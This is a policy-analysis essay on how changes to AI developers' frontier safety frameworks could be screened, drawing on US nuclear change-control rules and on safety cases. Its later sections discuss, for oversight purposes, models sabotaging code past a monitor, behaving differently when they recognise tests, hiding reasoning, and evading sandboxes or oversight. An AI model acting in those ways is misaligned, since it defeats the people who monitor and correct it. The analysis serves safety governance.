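| Anthropic (overall 34%) | Partly: one threshold includes a calculation, but the policy sets no limit on the probability of harm | Internally: the board approves it. California enforces a separate compliance framework without approving it | Yes: five versions in 2026, with details of safeguards in risk reports | Largely: named approvers, a change log and reasons, but no special test for weaker commitments |
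| OpenAI (overall 33%) | Partly: detailed thresholds and a figure for severe harm, but no limit on its probability | Internally: leadership decides, with board oversight. California enforces the legal framework, and the EU's AI Office receives a fuller version | Preparedness Framework: no, a rewrite was under way in August 2026. Frontier Governance Framework: published in May 2026 | Partly: a change log and reasons for version 2, but no special test for weaker commitments |
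| Meta (overall 21%) | Partly: concrete threat scenarios, but little on risk tolerance | No outside approval under SB 53 | Unclear for 2026 | Weakly documented: 15% for governance |
| Google DeepMind (overall 20%) | Partly: broad coverage of risks, with more discretionary language than Meta's | No outside approval under SB 53 | Unclear for 2026: updates "if deemed necessary" | Weakly documented: 12% for governance |
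| xAI (overall 16%) | Weakly: some threat scenarios, but the final text omitted the draft's capability thresholds | No outside approval under SB 53 | Doubtful: the Grok 4 release departed from the framework | Weakly documented: 16% for governance |

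## Does vague language make change screening impossible?

All five frameworks in the table above contain wording that two readers could interpret differently. Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it has kept its promises. A stronger claim is that vagueness makes it impossible to screen changes to a framework.

According to the argument for this claim, a commitment separates what a developer may do from what it may not, and a revision weakens the commitment if it permits something the old text ruled out. Suppose a developer writes, "We may pause development where appropriate." The developer complies whether or not it pauses, so the sentence rules nothing out. Replacing it with "We may consider slowing development" therefore can't permit anything new. Someone screening the change would find no weakened commitment,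 even if the developer deleted the sentence.

A firmer verb does not always help. If a developer writes "We will pause development if the risk is severe" but decides for itself what counts as severe, it can always continue and say that the risk was not severe.

This reasoning holds for a sentence that rules nothing out, but many sentences in the frameworks do rule something out. Vague wording also affects some parts of screening more than others. The reader has to locate the change, work out whether it makes the framework stricter or looser, and judge its effect on risk. Locating the change only requires comparing the two versions, however vague the wording is.

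### Thresholds, verbs and postponed safeguards

Some of the vagueness comes from thresholds that developers leave undefined. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two thresholds for models that could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They differ mainly in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI criticises the company for not explaining the distinction.

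Even without exact definitions, a reader knows that severe harm is worse than significant harm. If Google DeepMind moved a safeguard from the severe threshold to the significant one, the reader could tell that the safeguard would apply earlier, even without knowing where either threshold lies. But if the company's staff gradually became more reluctant to call a harm severe, the reader would not notice, because the text would stay the same.

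Discretionary verbs such as "may" remove an obligation rather than blur when it applies. If a developer's draft describes tests that it "would" run and the final version describes tests that it "may" run, a reader can see from the edit that a duty has become an option. Any later edit then starts from a text in which the tests are already optional. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) outlined thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Read literally, this would allow xAI to use none of them. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" even for major decisions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say.

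A developer can also postpone its choice of safeguards, which leaves readers with no specific safeguards to compare until it decides. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models more advanced than today's.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds and councils

In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, released in September as the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the threshold covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and the acceleration is measured against "historical rates".

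Dropping "can" makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that could double the pace of progress no longer meets it until somebody has used the model to do so. A reader can tell this without knowing what "substantially" means, because the word appears in both versions.

The other two edits are harder to interpret. Doubling was only an example, so Google DeepMind could already have decided that a 1.5-fold or a threefold acceleration was substantial. The old wording gave analysts a fixed period to measure from, whereas "historical rates" could refer to almost any period. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 15 in 2025, then reached 22 with a model's help. That is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate but only about 1.5 times the 2025 rate, so two analysts who chose different periods could disagree about whether the pace had doubled.

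The same revision removed a number from a threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.0, a model met the threshold if it cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". In version 3.0, the model must give enough help with such attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $80,000 would have met the old threshold. To apply the new one, someone has to estimate how much harm would follow and decide whether it is severe.

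Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed attention. Harm may well be a better guide than cost to which threats matter, since a cheaper attack does not always do more damage, but harm is also harder for an outsider to check.

Version 2.0 said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold. It named three councils, but only as examples after the words "such as", so the company never promised that a particular council would approve a response. Version 3.0 refers to the "appropriate governance function" and names no councils. Version 2.0 also promised, without qualification, that the company's AGI Safety Council would periodically review the framework's implementation, and Version 3.0 omits that promise. Readers can't tell from this omission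 whether oversight has changed, because the council may still do the reviews.

One deletion closely resembles the invented example of a sentence that rules nothing out. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that if available safeguards might not be sufficient, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 omits this. The company had never promised to halt anything, so a reader checking only for lost obligations would miss the deletion. Both versions require an internal body to approve the safety argument before a general release, so the omission matters mainly for development, where the company no longer mentions a hold as an option.

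### A yearly update becomes a yearly review

The changes in version 3.1, from April 2026, are smaller, but several have a clear direction. Version 3.0 committed Google DeepMind to updating the framework at least once a year. Version 3.1 requires only an annual review, which the company can complete without changing the framework. The practical loss is probably small, because an update with nothing to fix serves no purpose. None of the six entries in version 3.1's change log mentions this edit, but anyone comparing the two texts can find it.

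The company also changed when it must reassess an updated model. Version 3.0 required reassessment if the model had "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 requires it only if the company also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.0 had mentioned this concern as a reason for reassessment, but not as a condition. "Meaningful" and "material" are vague in both versions, but the added condition can only reduce the number of cases in which the company must reassess.

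Another edit made the framework stricter. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said it would accept a model's risk "if, for example," certain safeguards were in place. Version 3.1 deleted "for example", which made those safeguards requirements. The gain is limited because the company can still meet the security requirement by judging its own security adequate.

These edits show that a reader can screen some changes to a vague text. If both versions of a clause contain the same vague word, a reader can often tell from the rest of the sentence which version is stricter.

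### xAI's deadline

xAI dated the draft of its framework 20 February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) said that it planned to publish an updated version "within three months". The update came on 20 August, three months late. A reader needs only a calendar to establish this, because the draft gave a period.

In the August version, xAI said it planned to "continuously review and adjust" the framework. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) promised to review it "periodically", so nobody could now show that an update was late. xAI also reserved the right to change its approach as it learned more about future models, in almost the same words Google DeepMind had used in version 3.0.

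The August revision broadened the framework in one respect. The draft applied to "future AI systems not currently in development", whereas the August version covered "AI models such as Grok", which people were already using. But xAI also left out specific thresholds that had been in the draft, as Stelling and colleagues noticed. A reader can tell whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework but has no common scale for adding them up. One critic, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, concluded that the August version did very little to reduce risk.

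### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's change was the easiest to notice because it removed a well-known promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its ability to follow necessary safety procedures. The old policy also paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, as GovAI explains, so there was something specific to compare the change against.

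In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Firstpost reported a statement from Anthropic that it would "no longer abide by" its commitment to pause or delay new models, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

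A reader can therefore find the change, see that it loosened the policy, and find the company's reasons, as many outsiders did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The word "implicitly" had left some room for argument about how firm the promise was. The issue came up in the LessWrong discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound the company. The participant had originally asked them about an apparent promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many employees disputed that promise and, by this account, contrasted anything so vague with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment.

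This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates the value of explicit wording. Employees could dispute whether Anthropic had broken the vague promise, but the company said publicly when it gave up the explicit one.

The effect on risk is less clear, and comparing the two texts cannot settle it. Abandoning the commitment might have made little difference, or even helped, if a pause at Anthropic would have let less careful developers take the lead. But the loss could be serious if competitors would have followed Anthropic's example.

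| Revision | Is the direction clear? | What remains uncertain about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: "can or has been used" becomes "has been used" | Yes, looser | How long a capable model might go unused |
| Google DeepMind: "2020-2024 rates" becomes "historical rates" | No | Which period the company would choose |
| Google DeepMind: named councils become a "governance function" | Less specific; one firm promise lost | Whether the same people still decide |
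| Google DeepMind: yearly update becomes yearly review | Yes, slightly looser | Whether any needed update will be missed |
| xAI: existing models covered, but draft thresholds omitted | Mixed | How the wider coverage compares with the loss of thresholds |
| Anthropic: pause commitment removed | Yes, looser | What competitors would have done during a pause |

### Why later weakening leaves little trace

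Most of these changes were visible because the old text contained a date, a name, a number or a duty. Once a developer has removed these details, a reader has less to compare later versions against.

Suppose that in 2025 a developer promises to pause development if a model scores above 50 on a certain test. In 2026 it changes this to a promise to pause if a model poses a severe risk, and in 2027 it says only that it may pause. A reader can identify what each edit removed. In 2028 the developer replaces that with "may take appropriate measures", which changes the wording but removes no duties. It can then stop considering pauses altogether without editing the text.

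Tightening a loose clause is much easier to see. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that it "may" monitor the reasoning of models that could undermine human control. In version 3.1, it said it will apply additional safeguards, such as this monitoring, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. The company still decides what risk is acceptable, but it has committed to acting on its own finding.

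A reader who starts from a vague text can therefore detect improvements more easily than deterioration. This also distorts comparisons between developers. If a company withdraws two of its ten firm promises, the retreat is on record, so it can look worse than a company that promised nothing definite, even if the second company's practices have deteriorated more.

Even loose clauses do not make change screening impossible. Google DeepMind's "e.g. 2x" was not binding, but it gave readers a rough idea of what the company had in mind, and a reader could reasonably ask why it was removed. Screening can identify an edit that deserves an explanation, though it cannot establish that the developer has given up a commitment.

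### "More than a minimal increase"

Nuclear regulators also use inexact words. Before 1999, a US reactor licensee needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an analysed accident "may be increased". In an April 1997 draft report, NRC staff took this to include any increase, "however slight", and any uncertainty about whether an increase had occurred. The industry's guidance let licensees disregard an increase that was too small or uncertain to establish.

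The old test did not produce agreement, even though it seemed strict. NRC staff (1997) found that they and the licensees interpreted the rule differently and had different expectations of how to apply it. Screening had still continued for decades. NEI described the 1999 revision as the first in more than 30 years, and said people generally recognised that licensees had used the rule effectively.

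The strict reading also sent trivial changes to the NRC. In March 1998 the commission told its staff to write a rule allowing "minimal" increases, meaning increases greater than negligible ones. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, told the commissioners that nobody could distinguish "negligible" from "minimal" when an evaluation was qualitative. The staff had tried and failed to find a number that would work for all accidents and malfunctions.

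Some commenters complained that "minimal" was too vague. The NRC adopted it anyway, and a licensee now needs approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase". The NRC explained in its 1999 notice that the old wording had imposed a significant burden "with no clear safety benefits". It also gave guidance on what the new phrase meant.

The most precise guidance concerns radiation doses. An increase is minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the gap between the dose already calculated for an accident and the legal limit. If the NRC has set a lower guideline for that type of accident, the new dose must also not exceed that guideline. The NRC's worked examples, in rem (a unit of radiation dose), show how to apply these tests.

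| Accident | Calculated dose before | Dose after the change | Legal limit | 10% of the remaining gap | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-handling accident, plant A | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | No |
| Fuel-handling accident, plant B | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Rupture of a steam generator tube | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | No |
| Loss of coolant, dose to control-room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

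Plant B needs approval even though its final dose is lower than plant A's, because its increase of 40 rem is too large a departure from what the NRC had accepted. The control room needs approval for an increase of half a rem because its dose is already close to the limit. The NRC treated a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculation. If a fuel-handling dose already exceeded the guideline of 75 rem, a licensee could raise it from 77 to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2 rem.

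A weakness of the 10% rule is that each calculation starts from the current dose, so a licensee can use a tenth of the remaining gap several times. Where no lower guideline applies, seven maximum increases would use up about 52% of the original gap (1 − 0.9⁷). Still, two engineers applying the rule to the same change will get the same answer, and the industry kept it. NEI (2011) included the same calculation in draft guidance for plants based on certified designs.

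### One phrase with different baselines

The same phrase is less exact when applied to accident frequency. Most safety analysis reports had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, such as those that might occur once in a plant's life and those that probably would not. The NRC said that moving an accident into a more frequent class was more than a minimal increase, but that staying in the same class did not prove the increase minimal. To count as more than minimal, an increase had to be discernible and attributable to the change. This test helps engineers but leaves more to their judgement than the dose rule does.

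For equipment failures, the commission relied on design requirements instead of a number. If the equipment still met them after a change, the commission regarded the likelihood of a malfunction as no more than minimally increased. A change that pushed the stress in a pipe above the limit in the engineering code would be treated as increasing the likelihood more than minimally. An engineer who could not calculate how much likelier the pipe was to break could still compare its stress with that published limit.

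"Minimal" was therefore most useful where the NRC could attach it to a recorded quantity. For dose, a licensee had a calculated value and the law set a limit. Frequency was classified only roughly, so the guidance on it was rough too. The old "margin of safety" test was even less useful because it had no agreed reference point.

This is good evidence that an inexact test can work if the baseline is precise, but it gives less support to an AI framework in which both are inexact. An engineer can work with "no more than a minimal increase from 50 rem", but "no more than a minimal increase in severe risk" would give a developer no baseline to measure from. A comparison with a particular safeguard, such as Anthropic's plan for its misuse filters, is more promising because the company can keep the original filters and test against them.

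The two cases also differ in who interprets the vague word. A reactor licensee could not decide for itself that "minimal" meant half the remaining gap, because the NRC had published its own interpretation and could enforce it. Google DeepMind decides for itself what "severe" means in its framework. A regulator, or an outside body that the developer had agreed to follow, could narrow the meaning over time by deciding cases, even if the word stayed the same.

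### What developers gain from flexible wording

Google DeepMind gives a serious reason for its wording. It says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also expects the measures needed for a given level of security to change substantially. Like Anthropic, it avoids committing to a fixed list of controls.

The company takes its security levels from RAND, a research organisation, but adopts RAND's goals, not its specific measures. The framework quotes RAND's researchers, who warn that those measures are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could follow an old list of measures exactly and still fail to protect against a new way of stealing a model.

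The NRC accepted a similar argument in 1999, when it was considering how to replace the margin-of-safety test. One option would have required approval for any change to the input values behind a plant's technical specifications. The commission rejected it as too restrictive, because other margins could often accommodate a changed input safely.

Stelling and colleagues also allow that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. Uncertainty about future models is a good reason not to specify a filter for a model that nobody has built, but it explains only some of the vague wording in the frameworks. It does not explain why a company could not name the council that approves a release or give a date for its next review, or the loss of "2020-2024", a period that had already ended. The rate of progress in those years may be difficult to measure, but leaving the period unspecified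 does not make it easier.

### A marked list of binding commitments

The least demanding fix would be for each developer to mark which sentences in its framework are binding. The rest could remain as explanation, which the developer could edit freely. Drug companies already divide their applications this way when they identify established conditions. In their 1997 draft report, NRC staff listed a related option for reactors. The commitments they considered fundamental would come under formal change control, either by being added to the safety analysis report or through some other process.

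Much of the material already exists. Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 of its framework that it assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, although it allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also says that it releases models externally only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, and that it reviews the framework every year. These sentences could go on the list almost unchanged. Anthropic already puts its recommendations for the industry in a separate section of its policy and its commitments related to competitors in an appendix, which makes the different kinds of statement easier to tell apart.

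Other sentences would need more work. The entries below are invented, but they start from language in Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks.

| Present wording | Possible binding entry | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| The "appropriate governance function" approves a release | The AGI Safety Council approves each release in writing | Whether the council or its role has changed |
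| Progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" | Progress reaches twice the average rate for 2020–2024, by a published method | Whether the period, multiple or method has changed |
| Safeguards "may be determined" once a model reaches a threshold | The company records the chosen safeguards before release | Whether the current safeguards match the record |
| Review takes place "periodically" | The company reviews the framework by 30 June each year | Whether the review was late |

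Not every entry needs a number. The council entry names a body, and the safeguards entry requires a record that does not yet exist. That record would let a developer postpone its choice of safeguards and still give later readers something to compare. Where measurement is possible, a developer could use the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues recommend. Under these, once a model reaches a set figure for how dangerous it is, its safeguards must reach a corresponding figure for effectiveness.

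The developer would also have to control changes to the list itself. Otherwise it could move a sentence from the list into the explanatory text and then weaken it, much as a reactor licensee might delete a detail from its safety analysis report before changing the equipment. Removing an entry, or changing "will" to "may", would have to count as reducing a commitment. The developer could still make such a change, but would have to identify it and give its reasons.

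Some revisions would still be ambiguous. Before the 1999 reform, if NRC licensees replacing analogue equipment with digital systems were unsure whether the change might make an accident more likely, they had to assume that it might and seek approval. A developer could likewise treat any revision as a possible weakening if its direction was unclear. This would send more edits for review, so it would be practical only if the list were short.

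A developer might respond by marking very few sentences as promises. Even that would be informative, because Google DeepMind's current framework is 20 pages long and readers cannot easily tell which of its sentences the company regards as promises. If the company marked only three, readers would know to treat the rest as statements of intent.

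## Could a safety case for each model serve as the baseline?

Even a framework with a perfect list of binding commitments would not describe any particular model. An engineer who wanted to give a model a new tool could learn from the framework what the company had promised, but not what the model could already do or which safeguards were in place. A safety case records those things. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

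A safety case is therefore closer to an FSAR than a company policy is. Like an FSAR, it covers one system in its actual setting, describes the system's protections, and argues that they are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing a model, including training and fine-tuning, and deploying it. In the paper, "safe enough" means that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a case needs a standard of acceptable risk, which usually comes from another document.

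### A coding assistant

In an invented example, a company wants its engineers to use a model to write software, but worries that the model might slip harmful code into a live system. The safety case specifies the model version and states that the model can read the company's code and propose edits but can't reach the internet, and that each edit goes live only after an hour's delay. Company policy allows at most a 0.5% chance that a deliberate attempt by the model to do this would succeed.

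The case makes four claims. First, a harmful change would take three separate edits, because three parts of the live system check one another. Second, a monitor, which is a second program that reads every edit, catches at least 90% of harmful ones; it caught 180 of the 200 that the company planted. Third, the model does not try to insert harmful code, and it never tried in 2,000 test tasks that gave it the chance. Fourth, staff can block an edit within ten minutes of an alert.

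If the model made an attempt, the monitor would miss all three edits 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), well under the limit. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the monitor has a blind spot and all three edits fall into it, the true figure could approach 10%.

The company is now considering three changes. It could add a tool that lets the model publish code directly, fine-tune the model (train it further) on the company's own software, or switch to a cheaper monitor that catches only 80% of harmful edits.

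| Claim in the case | Publishing tool | Fine-tuning | Cheaper monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm takes three separate edits | Fails: one is enough | Holds | Holds |
| The monitor catches 90% | Retest on direct publishing | Retest on the new model's edits | Fails: 80% |
| The model does not try to cause harm | Retest with the tool | Retest | Holds |
| Staff can block an edit in time | Fails: edits go live at once | Holds | Holds if alerts are as fast |

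The publishing tool weakens the safety case most, even though it changes neither the model nor the monitor. A single edit could now cause harm, and the monitor could miss it up to 10% of the time, which is 20 times the limit.

With the cheaper monitor, the chance of missing all three edits rises to 0.8%, which is also over the limit. A monitor that caught 85% of edits would bring the chance to about 0.34%, which is within the limit. But 85% is below the 90% in the accepted case, so the change would screen in, as the 13-second diesel did, and the company might approve it after an evaluation.

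Fine-tuning is the hardest of the three to check because nobody can reliably predict how further training will affect a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, whereas an engineer who replaces a pump can trace which systems it feeds. The company would have to repeat the 2,000 test tasks and then test the monitor on the new model's edits, which might look different from the old model's.

The tests belong in the baseline for the same reason that the NRC controls a reactor's methods of calculation. If the company planted cruder edits in the next test, the cheaper monitor might also score 90%. Unlike a reactor's pump, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. If the fine-tuned model recognises tests more often than its predecessor, another perfect score in 2,000 tasks is weaker evidence than the first.

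### One argument for two models

Anthropic has already used one risk argument to cover a second model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and described the exercise as practice for duties the company's policy might later impose.

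The argument for Claude Opus 4 had three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also specified a "scope of applicability", a description of other models the conclusion would also cover.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that a later model, Opus 4.1, fell within that scope. This is much like screening a change to a reactor. Nobody had to build a new argument for Opus 4.1, because reviewers could compare it with a model that the existing argument covered. They needed non-public information for the comparison, including details of how the two models differed. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added some of this information to the public report.

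METR also found parts of the text too vague to compare a new model against. The claim about hidden reasoning did not specify how complex a task had to be, and METR suggested defining complexity by task length. With a limit of one hour, for example, a developer could test whether a new model exceeded it.

Another of METR's suggestions resembles the drug industry's established conditions. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. They had already asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions they expected the argument to depend on. An engineer could use a published list of this kind to see which changes needed a new review. Without one, the engineer has to guess whether a weaker result on one test undermines the conclusion or merely removes a supporting detail.

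### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026 on models still in training, OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

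A safety case for a training run can't describe the finished model, because the run keeps changing the model. The argument must therefore rely heavily on the conditions around it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. On alignment, staff look for faulty training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. On containment, they repeatedly attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, to find its weaknesses. They also keep records of every agent's actions that nobody can alter.

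Once the team has written its case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case's claims.

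OpenAI also wants plans for suspending every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The Department of Energy imposes a similar duty on a contractor that discovers a possible error in its safety analysis. In both situations, the safety argument can fail even though nobody has changed the system. A second trigger automatically pauses a run if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.

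A flaw in one model can also spread to others. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend), such as generating training data or grading other models' answers. If a grader turns out to be unsound, the safety cases for all the models it graded must be reviewed again.

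The procedure is more demanding than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on revising the framework itself, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines would hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the argument seriously, but it does not remove the pressure to launch. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* in October that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, senior reviewers may rarely feel able to use their veto.

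### The same model in three settings

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox. It tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely before and during staff use. After release, it also has to guard against public misuse. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

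Moving a model from research to staff use changes the system, even if the model stays the same. A claim that "the model cannot reach the internet" may hold in research and fail on the first day of staff use. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider use within the company (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). With a safety case for each stage, a reviewer could list the protections that the model was about to lose and so determine what that evaluation needs to establish.

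Some of OpenAI's November measures are specific enough to go into such a safety case. Training takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a safety case relied on that figure, an engineer could treat it much like the diesel's 12 seconds, so a new control system that took 50 seconds would need an evaluation even if it was better in other ways.

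### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is the most developed public document of this kind. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims and divides several of them into smaller ones. The claims range from the models' abilities to the likelihood that Anthropic would catch and limit harm. The section also lists the argument's limitations, and an appendix describes the monitoring of internal use.

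An engineer can match many changes to a particular claim. For instance, Anthropic argues that the training processes it used probably did not produce a hidden, pervasive tendency to cause harm, and it would have to reassess that claim if it adopted a new training process. Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause reversible harm inside the company, that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that staff would detect at least one in time. Moving a model into an unmonitored part of the company would weaken the second of these steps, much as the publishing tool undermined the invented case.

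Much of the argument depends on the opening claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight deliberately. Anthropic supports several later claims by citing the absence of observed sabotage, which is weak evidence if a model can hide what it does. A new model that was better at hiding its actions would therefore weaken several claims at once, even if it scored the same on every alignment test.

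METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

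This is a serious weakness in a baseline, even though both sides reached the same conclusion. Someone who thinks the July models were safe because they lacked the necessary skills would treat any gain in skill as a major change and might tolerate a weaker monitor for now. Someone who relies on the monitoring would do nearly the opposite. Reviewers have to accept the argument as well as the conclusion before an engineer can use that argument to screen a change.

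METR had similar doubts about other Anthropic reports. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

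### Who has seen the evidence?

The November review drew on far more information than the October one. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious users or competitors, but outside evaluators could examine that information and share their reasoned conclusions.

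The public still sees much less than the evaluators do. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

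A safety case can still serve as a baseline if it is confidential. A regulator can hold the full version and screen changes against it, while the public sees a summary. But METR is currently only an adviser. Its critical review may embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot block a change as the NRC can by refusing an amendment.

Two California bills may supply some of what is missing. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. They are among four bills passed by the legislature for which Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support in September. Qualified assessors would help satisfy the condition that someone other than the author accepts the baseline, provided that a developer could not ignore their verdict.

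### Can anyone make a convincing case?

The deepest objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover (2026) makes this argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project blog. Westover is criticizing a proposal that would require a developer to persuade outside auditors that a model was safe, and to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover expects the cases to be confusing and controversial, with heavy commercial pressure to approve them. Companies would then carry on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval".

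The invented coding assistant shows part of the problem. It passed all 2,000 tests, but by a standard statistical rule its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000). If engineers gave the model 100,000 tasks a week, that could mean 150 attempts at sabotage each week. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model can't tell the two apart. The company could still argue that a weak model's attempts would fail, but for a strong model it would have to rely on the monitor.

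METR's reviews support Westover on this point. In both 2025 and October 2026, the models' limited abilities were an important reason the reviewers agreed. That argument will stop working as models improve. Anthropic could claim in 2025 that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes, but in September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

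One reply is that a safety case can be useful even if it isn't conclusive. If a developer writes down that its argument depends on a monitor catching 90% of harmful edits, critics have a specific figure to dispute and engineers can notice if the rate falls. That is a good reason to write safety cases, but it doesn't justify approving changes because they match one. If the case is unconvincing, a dangerous model could match it, and the match would show only that the model is no worse than one that should not have been approved.

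A better reply is to limit what the case may authorise. A developer might have a strong argument for using a model offline with ten trained staff and a poor one for releasing it to the public. The baseline would then cover only the offline use, and any move beyond that would need a new case. This depends on auditors being willing to reject a weak case for public release, and Westover doubts that they would. Robinson's account of OpenAI partly supports that doubt, at least for reviewers inside a company.

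Westover prefers rules that avoid judging each model's safety, such as a six-month wait before developers may use a new model for AI research. Anyone with a reliable record of when the model was made could check compliance. The rule is crude, because waiting six months does not make a model safe, but it would be much harder to argue around than a 186-page report. A waiting period could also be combined with a safety case, and would give auditors time to read it.

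### Where does the system end?

A reactor has a site boundary and a known set of equipment, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions, the tools it can use, the programs that monitor it and the people giving it work. Customers may also connect it to software the developer has never seen. A safety case that covers only the model leaves out much of what could turn a mistake into harm, but one that covers everything connected to the model describes a system that changes many times a day.

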